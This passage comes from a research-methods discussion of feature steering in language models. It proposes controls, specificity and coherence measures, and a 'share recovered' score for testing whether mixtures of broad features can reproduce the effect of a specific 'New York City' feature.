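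The random features should fire on similar texts. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, used such controls when they changed single features while Gemma 3 models answered multiple-choice questions. Features selected for predicting errors shifted the models' preferences more than random active features did, but the direction of the shift was not stable when they changed the prompt format or the order of the options. A test of mixtures should therefore vary the prompts too, or a success might depend on one wording.

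To measure specificity, the researchers could compare the model's score for the target with its score for the closest rival. They should also ask the model about things the broad features don't imply, such as the subway or the five boroughs, without naming the city. A model that has only become more likely to write "New York" would do badly on these questions.

Coherence needs its own measures. In some of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's conditions, word variety fell to about a third of normal, but the usual checks for very short answers and repeated words found no failures. The probability that the unsteered model assigns to the text can also mislead, because it can be high for repeated phrases and low for a real change of style. A better set of measures would include word variety, human ratings and accuracy on unrelated questions.

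The main result could be a single score:

share recovered = (M − B) / (S − B)

Here M, S and B are the target's lead over its closest rival with the mixture, the specific feature and the best single broad feature, respectively. If the leads are 2.0, 3.5 and 0.5, the share recovered is (2.0 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5), or 50%. A score of 1 means the mixture gives the target the same lead as the specific feature, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the best single broad feature. The score is useful only when the specific feature clearly does better than every broad one, and it should be reported with the coherence results for all three conditions.

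If the mixture made the model rank New York City above Albany and Los Angeles but not above Buffalo, the model would have combined the two descriptions without gaining what distinguishes New York City from other places that fit both. If New York City also ranked above Buffalo, the model's later layers would probably have supplied the missing part, unless the model already ranked the two cities that way without steering. If the remainder alone worked as well as the specific feature, the broad features would contribute little to the effect, however much of the direction they explained.
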